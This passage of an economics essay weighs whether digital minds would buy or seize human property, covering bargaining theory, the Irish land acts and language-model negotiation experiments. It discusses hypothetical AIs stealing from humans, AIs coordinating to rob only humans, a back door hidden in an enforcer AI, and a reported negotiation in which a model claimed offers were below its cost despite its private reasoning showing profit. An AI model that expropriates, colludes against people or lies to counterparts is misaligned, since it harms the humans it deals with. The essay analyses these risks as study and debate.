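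But one mind stealing one plot would probably not move the markets much, and if it did, other investors would bear most of the loss while the thief kept the whole plot. So a digital mind could want human property to be safe in general and still profit from stealing some of it. Assadi suggests that AIs might police each other to prevent this, but they would have to be good at it. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of taking something from humans, and that once one has done so, the others have less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one takes something is 39 percent. With 1,000 it is over 99 percent.

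The value of q also depends on whether humans would fight back. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a game in which an AI that wants zinc either buys it or steals it, and humans then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. If recovering a plot worth 100 would cost its owner 140, the owner may well give up, and a thief who knows this can treat q as close to 1. A state with a policy of pursuing every theft can deter more than a single owner can, because it also has future thefts to prevent.

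### Takers with nobody to fear

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world. An AI that could replace the whole economy by itself would not need other owners' confidence. In January 2026 he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 percent. The exception could also apply to a large population of AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate.

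Thompson is more hopeful about a dominant AI. If it is patient, it will take only part of what humans produce, because ruined humans would produce less for it to take later. If it has no lasting interest in humans, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so it has to pay in advance for anything else. And when several AIs compete, humans can move away from the greediest. All of this protects what humans have yet to make, but not the plot of land, which already exists and which its owner can't take along when fleeing. The threat of producing less or leaving also wouldn't help humans whose work had become worthless.

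A group of AIs might also coordinate well enough to agree to rob only humans and trust each other to stop there. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they can't verify each other's secrets or commit their future selves. AIs might jointly design another AI to enforce the deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that Amazon coordinates far better than an ice-cream seller on the beach and still doesn't rob him. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the seller lives under a government stronger than Amazon.

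Filan offers a harsher comparison, noting that people who expect more powerful minds to arrive one day still eat pigs, which clearly don't want to die. Assadi answers that pigs don't respect anyone's rights, whereas humans can take part in a system of mutual restraint. He also thinks that few people today have considered how future AIs might judge their example, while AIs will know that better AIs are coming.

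A rule that protected only AI owners would be much easier to arrange than perfect coordination. Every AI knows that it isn't human, so an obsolete AI could see humans lose all their property without concluding that it would be next. Assadi replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that mixed groups of humans and AIs may have more in common than all AIs do. He thinks the division would become dangerous if humans denied AIs rights, and compares the result to slave revolts in which rebels killed free people indiscriminately.

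That is a good reason to give AIs property rights, but it doesn't show that AIs would go on respecting human ones. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, notes that for much of history only economic elites had secure property. In Langtry's model, an elite can steal from everyone else or use their resources for public goods such as roads. Each member's share of stolen goods shrinks as the elite grows, but everyone can use a road. Suppose each unit spent on public goods is worth 0.02 to every person. An elite of 10 would rather steal, because each member gets 0.1 of every unit stolen. In an elite of 50, each member gets 0.02 either way, so the elite no longer gains more by stealing.

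A small elite may therefore admit new members until it reaches 50, because the people still outside will work harder once they expect the elite to build roads instead of stealing from them. It has no reason to go further, and Langtry concludes that property rights never extend to everyone. An AI elite would have even less reason to include humans who had stopped producing anything. Assadi could object that Langtry assumes the elite's own rights are permanent, when the question is whether taking from outsiders would make insiders feel unsafe.

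The British colonisation of Tasmania is the case that worries Assadi most. In his account, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, though he notes some of this is disputed. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief colonial war and removed the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. He calls this the most plausible case he knows of in which taking everything was clearly in the takers' interest.

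Assadi gives two reasons why humans and AIs may differ from the settlers and the people they dispossessed. The gap in technology between those two peoples was enormous from first contact, and they had never shared a system of property. If AIs instead develop gradually, and spend decades trading with humans and owning shares in the same companies, taking human property would disrupt markets that the AIs use themselves. But nothing in his account suggests that the settlers began to fear for their own farms. They could take everything from one group and still trust each other's titles, and a rule protecting only AIs' property would require the same trust among AIs.

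Sharing a system does not fully protect property either. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted American-style farming and government, but still lost their land. Assadi blames racism and a failure to police settlers, and argues, perhaps rightly, that taking the land was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers.

### Promises from whoever makes the law

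Digital minds may be able to take human property legally. In the interview, Assadi says he expects some owners to lose property in future wars and revolutions, and his argument is mainly about total expropriation. A government that taxes away a third of somebody's wealth doesn't usually cause a panic, so other owners' fear of being next does much less to prevent it.

The Coase theorem suggests that humans and digital minds should be able to bargain their way out of a harmful tax. If the tax would cost humans more than it would raise for digital minds, humans could pay them not to impose it. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that this "political Coase theorem" fails in practice because whoever holds political power cannot credibly promise not to use it later. A court can hold a buyer and a seller to their deal, but a ruling group that makes a deal with its subjects controls the courts or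 can change the law they apply.

Suppose a human landowner could spend 100 on a better power connection that would add 150 to the value of their land. A digital majority promises not to tax the increase. Once the connection is built, the majority can tax away the 150, leaving the owner with a loss of 100. An owner who expects this won't build, and the net gain of 50 is lost. Even if the majority sincerely wants to keep its promise, it may be unable to prove that it will, or that the next government will.

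The same problem affects sales. If a legislature taxes 80 percent of the 250 sale price after the sale, the seller keeps 50, which is half of the least they would have accepted. This amounts to taking the plot with poor compensation, even though the seller agreed to every term of the contract. A seller who expected the tax would ask for at least 500 to keep 100, and the digital mind would refuse because the plot is worth only 400 to it. Any expected tax above 75 percent would prevent the sale.

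Taxing land that owners keep has the opposite effect. If the owner must pay 60 in tax to keep the plot, keeping it is worth only 40 to them, so they will accept any price above 40. The digital majority has then taken most of the plot's value before anyone makes an offer. A tax that applied equally to all landowners would still fall mainly on humans if they owned most of the land.

Salib and Goldstein are not very worried about heavy taxes on AIs without votes. They note that few governments tax foreign companies or non-citizens so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trading with them. The same point could apply to outvoted humans. But foreign companies can often leave or stop investing, while human landowners can't move their land. Once humans have nothing but land to offer, the majority would lose little trade by taxing them heavily.

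In the early years, buying property depends on humans keeping a promise not to confiscate what digital minds save. A digital mind might plan to save for 20 years to buy a plot of land, only for a human legislature to confiscate its savings in the nineteenth year. A mind that expects this has little reason to save, and one that has lost its savings can no longer pay for the plot and has nothing left to lose by trying to take it. Humans might be tempted to confiscate the savings because they expect digital minds to become stronger later. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI (2020)* points out that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power, because such shifts create this kind of commitment problem.

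Langtry cites earlier work by Acemoglu and James Robinson in which ruling elites facing revolution solve the problem by giving the poor the vote, since the poor would not believe a mere promise of better policies. Humans could similarly demand a legislative chamber that only they elect, with a veto over changes to property law. This would protect them as long as digital minds respected the constitution, but it would require a majority to accept permanent limits on its own votes.

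Mixed ownership would rely less on constitutional promises. If humans own 10 percent of an investment fund and digital minds own 90 percent, a tax on the fund that takes 100 from humans also takes 900 from digital minds, who would have good reason to vote against it. However, the majority could tax the human shareholders directly instead.

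## Would the resources go to those who benefit most?

Even if digital minds buy human property instead of seizing it, a plot of land goes to the highest bidder, who may not be the one that would get the most well-being from it. A richer mind that hardly needs the land can outbid one that would benefit greatly but has very little money.

### How wealth affects a bid

A buyer's maximum bid is the price at which buying would leave it exactly as well off as not buying. If w is the buyer's wealth, U is its well-being and p is the maximum bid, then

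U(w − p, with the plot) = U(w, without the plot).

Suppose, for illustration, that well-being equals ln(w), the natural logarithm of wealth, plus a benefit b for whoever has the plot. With a logarithm, extra money matters less to the rich, so going from 50 to 100 adds as much well-being as going from 500 to 1,000. A benefit of 2 is very large on this scale, since a mind would have to multiply its wealth by about seven to gain as much. Solving for the bid gives

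p = w(1 − e⁻ᵇ).

A human who owns the plot, has 500 in other wealth and gets a benefit of 0.18 from the land would need about 99 to sell it, close to the minimum price of 100 used so far. Suppose two digital minds compete to buy it.

| | Wealth | Benefit from the plot | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human owner | 500 | 0.18 | Asks at least 99 |
| Poor digital mind | 50 | 2 | Bids at most 43 |
| Rich digital mind | 1,000 | 0.2 | Bids at most 181 |

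The poor mind would benefit ten times as much as the rich one, but it can bid less than a quarter as much. Its bid of 43 is already 86 percent of its wealth. Even if the plot made this mind a million times happier, it would bid less than the 50 it has, which is well below the owner's price of 99.

So the rich mind buys the plot. At a price of 140, the owner's well-being rises by 0.07 and the rich mind's by 0.05, a total of about 0.12. If the owner had given the plot to the poor mind instead, total well-being would have risen by 1.82, about fifteen times as much. But the plot would have to be free or nearly free. If someone forced the owner to sell it to the poor mind for 43, the owner would be worse off and the mind would be no better off than before.

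In the original example, the digital mind bid 400. A mind with a benefit of 2 and wealth of 463 could make that bid, but so could a mind with a benefit of 0.04 and wealth of 10,000. In the second case, the plot moves from a human who gets a benefit of 0.18 from it to a mind that gets 0.04. Both are still better off after a sale at 250, but only because the money is worth much more to the human than to the mind.

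These sums assume that a unit of well-being is the same for every mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the usual way of deriving utility from choices doesn't support such comparisons, because multiplying someone's utility by a constant doesn't change their choices. Suppose a mind with wealth of 1,000 gets ten times as much well-being as the rich mind from everything, including money. Its well-being is 10 ln(w) + 10b. The tens cancel when it works out its bid, so it bids 181, like the rich mind. It would surely count as a super-beneficiary, but nobody could discover this from its bids.

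Equal wealth would therefore solve only part of the problem. If both minds had 500, the one with a benefit of 2 would bid 432 and the one with a benefit of 0.2 would bid 91, so the plot would go to the mind that wanted it more relative to money. But a mind that got ten times as much benefit from everything, including money, would still have no advantage in the bidding.

### Borrowing and buying together

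A buyer without money can sometimes borrow it, but a mind can't repay a loan with well-being. If cheap power at the plot cut the poor mind's running costs by 8 a year, the mind could repay a loan of 100 at 5 percent interest in about 20 years. If the plot only made the mind happier, it would have no extra money for repayments, and a sensible lender would refuse the loan however large the gain in happiness. The lender could take the plot as security, but then the mind would keep the land only as long as it could make the payments.

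Credit therefore favours minds that can turn land into income. These could also be the minds that get the most well-being from land, for instance if happy minds work better, but there is no general reason to expect this. Borrowing does help minds that have little saved but will earn high wages, such as newly trained ones with a rare skill, though there won't be many of these if copying drives wages down to running costs.

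Poor minds could also buy together. Suppose a hundred minds with 50 each split the plot, and each gets a benefit of 0.02 from its share. Each would bid 0.99, for a total of 99, which just meets the owner's minimum. This is more than twice what one of them could bid for the whole plot, because each spends only 2 percent of its wealth. But a group that shared a total benefit of 2 in this way could never bid more than 100, however many members it had, so it would still lose to the rich mind.

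### Is wealth worth maximising?

Legal scholars debated this problem around 1980. Richard Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, had proposed that the law should aim to maximise society's wealth, measured by what owners would accept for their property and what others would pay for it. By this standard, moving the plot from the human to the rich mind adds 82 to society's wealth, while moving it to the poor mind subtracts 56, because the poor mind would pay only 43 for it.

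Posner knew that this differs from maximising happiness. His textbook *Economic Analysis of Law* gives the example of a scarce growth hormone. A poor family needs it to prevent their child's dwarfism, and a rich family wants it to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. The hormone is worth more to the rich family in Posner's sense, because they will pay more for it, though he accepts that it would produce more happiness in the poor family.

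The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980) argues in *Is Wealth a Value?* that wealth in this sense has no value at all. He imagines that Derek would sell a book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. Society is now $1 wealthier, but Dworkin thinks it is no better in any respect. He then supposes that Derek is poor and ill, and would sell the book, one of his few comforts, only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 on the off chance that he reads it someday. The same transfer still increases wealth by $1, but total happiness falls sharply.

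The same thing happens if the mind with wealth of 10,000 simply takes the plot. Society's wealth rises by 300, but total well-being falls by 0.14.

Posner (1980) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Value of Wealth*. A year earlier, in *Utilitarianism, Economics, and Legal Theory*, he had argued that people in a market mostly get rich by supplying what others want, so a society that pursues wealth also rewards hard work and usefulness to others. This reasonably defends the rich mind if it earned its 1,000 by, say, curing diseases. If land always went to whoever needed it most, minds would also have less reason to earn anything. But a digital mind could work just as hard and stay poor because its developer had sold a million copies of it. Posner accepted the harsh implication that people who can't earn enough to live on have no say in where resources go unless someone with money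 cares about them.

The purchase proposal doesn't depend on Posner's theory. It forbids the tyrant's transfer, because Derek would have to agree and would get at least $2. If he is ill and sells the book to pay for medicine, both he and Amartya are better off, although Amartya may never read it. So a defender of purchase can agree with Dworkin that wealth has no value in itself and still say that sales are better than takings, but can't also say that sales put things where they do the most good.

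It is easy to make that second claim without noticing. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines AI agents negotiating on behalf of everyone affected by a proposed building. The project goes ahead only if the developer will pay more than the residents' asking price, which he says leads to "the most valuable use of the resource". He also notes that a polluter is more likely to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, a wealthy seaside area near New York, even if the true social cost is higher in the favela. His remedy is for the agents of 10,000 residents to form a bargaining coalition almost instantly.

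This would solve the problem of organising, but the residents would still be poor. Suppose pollution lowers each resident's well-being by 0.1. Ten thousand favela residents with wealth of 10 each would accept about 10,500 in total to put up with it, while a thousand richer residents with 10,000 each would want more than a million. The factory would still go to the favela, where it would harm ten times as many people, although they would be paid.

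For some community decisions, Krier would replace bids with votes that count equally regardless of wealth. But a vote counts the same whether the voter would gain 2 or 0.2, and a mind that can copy itself can create extra votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share its own vote with its copies, which would remove the incentive to make copies for their votes.

### Giving poor minds money

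If the problem is that some minds are poor, the obvious remedy is to give them money to bid with. The poor mind in the example would need another 64 to reach the owner's minimum price and another 160 to match the rich mind. If the state took the money from the rich mind, about 132 would be enough, because the tax would also lower the rich mind's bid. Redistribution among digital minds would also have the advantage of leaving human property alone. However, the rich mind might reasonably object that the ban on redistributing possessions protected only humans.

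An equal payment to everyone is harder to sustain. Suppose a budget of 10,000 a year gives 100 each to 100 humans. If 900 digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets 10, which might run a cheap digital mind but wouldn't feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom expect fast-copying minds to exhaust a basic income this way. Paying according to benefit would be worse for humans, since the same money could buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring anyone who creates a new mind to post a bond that covers its needs, or setting a quota on new minds.

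The state could instead give money only to the minds with the most to gain, but it would have to identify them. Every mind would have reason to claim a benefit of 2, and an official would be no better able to check that claim than the assessor was to value Taney's land.

Private donors face the same uncertainty, though they risk only their own money. Suppose a donor spends 182, just enough to outbid the rich mind, and gives the plot to the poor one. This adds 2 to the poor mind's well-being, whereas giving it the 182 in cash would add only about 1.5. But giving 18.2 to each of ten minds that have 50 would add about 3.1 in total. A donor who cared only about total well-being might therefore do better to let the rich mind have the land and divide the money among many poor minds.

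### How Irish tenants bought their farms

The state can also lend to poor buyers when banks won't. The United Kingdom did this on a huge scale in Ireland, where tenant farmers and landlords had been in conflict for decades. According to the Irish Farmers Journal, there was no real market in land because banks were unwilling to lend. George Wyndham, the chief secretary for Ireland, needed a price at which landlords would sell and tenants would buy without British taxpayers having to pay.

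Under the *Irish Land Act 1903*, usually called the Wyndham Act, the state lent tenants the purchase price, which they repaid over 68½ years at 3.25 percent a year. Of this, 2.75 was interest and the rest went into a fund to pay off the loan. For the most recently fixed rents, the state had to approve a loan to a sitting tenant if the yearly payment would be between 10 and 30 percent below the rent. Landlords also received a cash bonus of 12 percent of the price, from a fund of up to £12 million.

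*From landlord to rentier* (Mc Carthy 2017) gives the example of a tenant who paid £100 a year in rent and bought the farm for £2,461, which reduced the yearly payment to £80. With the bonus, the landlord received about £2,756, which would bring in £96 a year if invested at 3.5 percent, the return that contemporaries assumed. The tenant was £20 a year better off and the landlord only £4 worse off, before counting the cost of collecting rent, which the landlord no longer had to pay. Cheap government borrowing, a very long loan and the bonus made up the difference.

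The longer loan also raised the total cost to the tenant. According to figures given to Parliament (Hansard, 1906), a £1,775 purchase would cost a tenant £3,017 over 42½ years under the previous law of 1896, and £3,951 over 68½ years under the Wyndham Act.

By 1921, the Act and the laws that followed it had transferred 256,735 holdings, covering 9.2 million acres, for about £82 million. Wyndham had told Parliament that the state had not lost a penny on 73,000 earlier purchases.

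On Irish terms, a digital mind that could spare 5 a year could borrow about 154, compared with 100 if it paid 5 percent in interest alone. With 30 of savings added, it could outbid the rich mind's 181. But it would have to keep up the payments for 68½ years, and if its wage fell by even 1, it would start missing payments. The Irish tenants were safer because they were already paying more in rent than they would owe on the loan. The closest digital equivalent would be a mind that already rented its servers from a human and wanted to own them. A mind that would be happier on the plot but earn no more there would find it just as hard to repay the state as to repay a bank.

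Cheap credit can also push up prices, so some of the subsidy goes to sellers. The MP T. P. O'Connor told Parliament that land had sold for an average of 16 years' rent since 1886, against more than 20 under Wyndham's bill. Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, estimated that landlords would get £40 million too much, and wanted compulsory purchase as a cheaper alternative. The evidence on prices per acre is mixed. Mc Carthy cites an average of £13.30 for sales up to March 1906, well above the £9.20 to £10.50 paid under earlier laws, but calculates an average of only £8.91 across the Wyndham Act and its successors. The land may also have differed in quality. Many Liberals called the bonus a bribe. The Irish nationalist John Dillon agreed, but saw no other way to end the conflict and thought it a better use of money than policing.

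The sales were also less voluntary than they look. Land courts had been cutting rents since 1881. A rent of £100 before the first review had typically fallen to about £64 by 1896, and landlords expected more cuts. That lowered the price at which they would sell, as a tax on land would. Tenants could face pressure too. Mc Carthy notes that when the state bought a whole estate to resell and three-quarters of its tenants agreed to buy, the rest had to buy or leave.

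Open compulsion came later, with the 1909 Land Act (Irish Statute Book), which allowed the state to buy poor, overcrowded estates compulsorily when negotiations with the owner failed. Augustine Birrell, now chief secretary, had assured Parliament that the state could use its compulsory powers only after such a failure (Hansard 1909). A year later an MP asked whether the board responsible for the poorest western districts would force landlords to sell if they refused, and Birrell said it would if necessary (Hansard 1910).

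When the Irish Free State was founded in 1922, 114,000 tenants had still not bought their land. Its parliament then passed the *Land Act, 1923* (Irish Statute Book), which transferred all remaining tenanted land, with some exceptions, to a state commission on an appointed day at a price fixed by or under the Act. Owners could appeal on points of law but not against the judge's final decision on price. Soon after Irish voters gained control of the state, landowners had lost the right to refuse a sale and kept only a right to payment. Human landowners under a digital majority could be in a similar position.

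### Paying for what one is already owed

All of these schemes help a digital mind to pay, but a more basic objection is that it shouldn't have to. The owner of a stolen bicycle can demand it back without offering a fair price. A super-beneficiary with a just claim to some of the world's land could likewise demand that land without paying for it.

The Irish case supports the complaint. Mc Carthy calls the Wyndham Act the biggest change in Irish landownership since the confiscations of the seventeenth century. A tenant whose ancestors had lost their farm in those confiscations might have spent 68½ years paying for it, with the proceeds going to the heirs of whoever had been given it.

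Digital minds' complaint would be that they arrived after others had claimed everything, not that someone took their ancestors' land. Shulman and Bostrom argue that even if nobody's rights are violated, super-beneficiaries could have stronger moral claims than humans to state aid and natural resources, which would reduce the share humans could defensibly claim. They also discuss the principle that minds with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Human children get food and schooling without first earning the money, so if a humanlike digital mind has the same moral status, making it start with nothing needs a justification.

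A defender of purchase can reply that the starting distribution is a separate question. If the plot rightfully belongs to the digital mind, the human should return it and no sale is needed. The proposal covers what happens once rightful owners have their property, and any just distribution will need some rule for later transfers. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics supports this separation. Under demanding conditions, including competitive markets and redistribution that doesn't discourage work, a society can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade.

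The reply is correct, but who ends up with the land still depends on who owns it first. Suppose the poor mind is given the plot and still has its 50 in other wealth. It would now refuse to sell for less than about 319, so it would turn down the rich mind's 181 and keep the land, whereas the rich mind gets the land if the human starts with it.

Opponents can also use the separation to justify expropriation. Someone who thinks digital minds are justly owed 99 percent of the world can call the transfer a correction of the starting distribution and promise to respect property afterward. To rule this out, a defender of purchase has to argue that humans are entitled to at least most of what they now hold, because the case for buying instead of taking doesn't establish that.

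The conflict would be milder if most future wealth came from resources that nobody owns yet. Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that would give 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. They argue that this would be nearly as good by total utilitarian standards as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Because the world would be many orders of magnitude richer, it could also be at least 90 percent as desirable, from an ordinary human perspective, as humans having it all. If digital minds received most of the new resources, they could afford to buy land that humans already own at prices the owners accepted. But under present law, the companies that built the digital minds could claim whatever the minds found or made, and a mind that wanted a share would have to buy it from them.

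## Why might a sale that would benefit both sides fail?

If a digital mind would pay 400 for a plot of land and its human owner would sell it for 100, any price in between would benefit both, but they may still fail to agree on one. Arranging the sale could cost more than the 300 they would gain between them. Each side may also hold out for too much, because neither knows the worst price the other would accept.

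### The cost of making a deal

Economists usually sort transaction costs into search, negotiation and enforcement. For the plot, enforcement means making sure that the buyer pays and the seller transfers the land.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower these costs dramatically. An agent here is software that acts for someone in a market, and the human owner could have one too. It can request and compare many quotes at once, and because it costs little to run, it can keep many negotiations open for months. Their example is an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, thinks that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might one day cost pennies in computing.

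In the earlier example, transaction costs of 310 were enough to prevent the sale. The table splits them into invented figures to show which costs agents might change.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 60 | 5 |
| Negotiation | 150 | 15 |
| Enforcement | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 310 | 100 |
| Surplus left after costs | None, so no sale | 200 |

The cost of enforcement falls least because much of the work happens away from a computer. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a program holds the buyer's money until the seller has done their part. This would protect the seller from a buyer who doesn't pay. But if the seller refuses to move out, somebody has to go to the house to evict them. Krier accepts that the whole system depends on state courts, and that enforcing some small contracts might cost more than the contracts are worth.

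Agents would also create problems. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when software can apply for jobs at almost no cost, employers get too many applications to read. Similarly, the owner of a well-connected plot might receive 50,000 offers, most of them from buyers without the money. Requiring a deposit with each offer would exclude these buyers, but also some serious ones who are short of cash. One buyer could pose as many, so the owner would need a way to check identities. Attackers might trick an agent into revealing private information, and sellers might respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare. Krier adds the costs of computing, setup and privacy protection, and proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents for people who can't afford them.

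An agent also has to know what its client wants. Shahidi and colleagues think this is easier when the client is selling a house, and mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, than when the client is buying one and may care about dozens of things. If so, human landowners should be relatively easy for an agent to represent, except those who care what happens to the land afterwards.

### Neither side knows the other's price

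Even if agents cut all these costs to zero, a sale can still fail. Suppose the owner's minimum is 100, but the digital mind knows only that it is somewhere between 0 and 500. The owner is just as uncertain about the mind's maximum. If the owner admits to 100, the mind will offer 101, so the owner asks for more. The mind bids less than its maximum for the same reason. Sometimes the two exaggerate so much that they miss a deal both would have liked.

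Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can completely avoid this. Their theorem is about one buyer and one seller of a single item, who care only about their average gain. Each knows their own value for the item but not the other's. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so that a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Under these conditions, no procedure can have all four of these properties:

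- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each side does best by being honest about its value, as long as the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- No outsider has to put in money.

One way to make both sides honest is to charge the buyer the seller's stated minimum and pay the seller the buyer's stated maximum. Lying can't improve anyone's price, because what each side says affects only whether the sale happens. But if the owner's minimum is 100 and the digital mind's maximum is 400, the mind pays 100, the owner receives 400, and somebody else has to supply the missing 300. Charging both sides a fee to take part wouldn't cover this. A mind that valued the plot at almost nothing would expect almost no gain and refuse to pay the fee, and every other mind could pretend to value the plot as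 little. The theorem shows that no other set of payments avoids the problem.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out the standard example, also in 1983. The buyer's value v and the seller's minimum c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the "linear equilibrium", the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and neither could gain by changing strategy alone. They trade only if

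2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4.

On a scale from 0 to 500, the digital mind therefore has to value the plot at least 125 more than the owner does.

| Mind's maximum | Owner's minimum | Mind bids | Owner asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 308 | 192 | Sale at 250 |
| 200 | 50 | 175 | 158 | Sale at 167 |
| 200 | 100 | 175 | 192 | No sale, and a surplus of 100 is lost |

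To find the average loss, let d be the difference v − c. When both values are uniform, a positive difference of d has a probability density of 1 − d. If every worthwhile sale happened, the average surplus would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The equilibrium loses every sale with d below 1/4, so the integral starts at 1/4 and comes to 9/64, about 84 percent of the possible surplus. Although 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, only about 16 percent of the surplus is lost, because the failed sales are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure without a subsidy does better in this example.

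The loss can be larger when the values follow other distributions, but the best available procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, and also proved that no higher fraction can be guaranteed. Earlier work had shown only that the guaranteed fraction was between 0.317 and 0.736.

The theorem might not apply to a rich super-beneficiary, because it requires some doubt about whether a sale is worthwhile. If everyone knew that the mind would pay more than 300 and the owner would accept less than 200, both would always agree to a fixed price of 250. The problem is worse for poorer minds, whose bids are close to what owners want, and for owners who may be unusually attached to their land.

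### Would cleverer bargainers do better?

Bargaining faster doesn't remove the loss, because the theorem applies to every procedure, including one in which two agents exchange a million offers in a second. A mediator who knew both agents' strategies could ask them what the property is worth to them and then produce the same outcome as their bargaining would, so they would have no reason to lie. Since the theorem rules out a perfect mediator, it also rules out a perfect bargaining procedure. Greater intelligence mainly helps each side work out how much to misstate what the property is worth to it.

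The two sides could agree more easily if they could prove what the plot is worth to each of them. A program could read both values, set the price halfway between them and then delete them. A program might one day be able to inspect a digital mind this way, but a human's minimum price isn't stored anywhere it could read. Both sides would also have to trust the program to delete the values, since an owner who learns that a mind would pay 400 might demand 399. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that people can't credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it, and that AI agents don't solve this problem by themselves.

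In recent experiments, language models have closed most worthwhile deals, but few of these experiments match the theorem's conditions. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the closest. Five models bargained over 600 products, each playing buyer and seller against every model, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Neither side knew the other's limit, and for 200 of the products no price would have suited both. When some price suited both sides, the models closed between 86 and 98 percent of deals, depending on the model and its role. They also made some deals they should have refused. When no price suited both sides and GPT-4.1 was selling to OpenAI's o3, it went below its own minimum 11.5 percent of the time. All five models (o3, GPT-4.1, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3) are now well out of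 date.

Such high rates don't contradict the theorem, which is about bargainers who pursue their own interests perfectly. Models that exaggerate less than would serve them best will close more deals but gain somewhat less themselves. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Models haggled over groceries for up to six rounds, with limits chosen so that a deal always benefited both sides. Five models with no extra training for the task, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, closed 97.5 to 100 percent of deals. But when a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to maximise its own profit as both buyer and seller, the two sides' total gains fell. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

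*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured surplus directly in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and a good contract was always possible. The agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time and realised 95.4 percent of the available surplus. They took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in theory, and discounting for this delay at the experiment's rates reduced the share of surplus realised to 66 percent. The delay would hardly matter for a land sale, since a round takes the agents only seconds. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all now outdated) never did.

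The most recent evidence is from November 2026. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are close to the current best. One experiment resembles the standard example, with both values drawn evenly from 20 to 100, but it used only pairs for which a deal was possible. Knowing more about the other side often helped. Two copies of GPT-5.1 that could exchange four messages agreed 70 percent of the time if they knew only that a worthwhile price existed, and 93 percent if they knew each other's exact values. For Grok 4.7, with six messages, the rate rose from 80 to 100 percent.

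In one failed negotiation, the seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, would have paid up to 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each time, the seller replied that the offer was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would give it a profit. The buyer took the claim seriously and went no higher than 26. The seller rejected that offer in the last message, and both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues warn that one conversation can't establish an intent to deceive. But the textbook equilibrium would also predict no sale, because on a range of 80 the two values would have to differ by at least 20 for a sale to happen, and here they differed by 4.2.

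Full information can also reduce the gains from trade. In another experiment, two agents traded two kinds of goods. When copies of GPT-6 Sol learned exactly how much the other valued each good, instead of just how it ranked them, their total gains fell from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum, and they made more counteroffers that increased their own share but reduced the total. With the same extra information, the gains of copies of the weaker GPT-6 Luna rose from 69 to 79 percent.

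Humans bargain imperfectly too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips for real money in groups of three, with only nine proposals per game. With three kinds of chip, people realised 59 percent of the possible surplus, while GPT-4o, which is long outdated, realised 62 percent and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both. None of these five studies had humans bargain with models, as a human selling land to a digital mind might have to.

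### Asking more to sell than one would pay to buy

Many people want more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In the best-known experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990) gave mugs that sold for $6 at the university shop to 22 of 44 Cornell students and let the students trade. Because the mugs were given out at random, about half of the owners should have valued theirs less than a student without one did, so about 11 mugs should have been sold. In four rounds of trading, the students sold only 4, 1, 2 and 2. The typical owner wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The same students had earlier traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as theory predicted, so they seem to have understood how the market worked.

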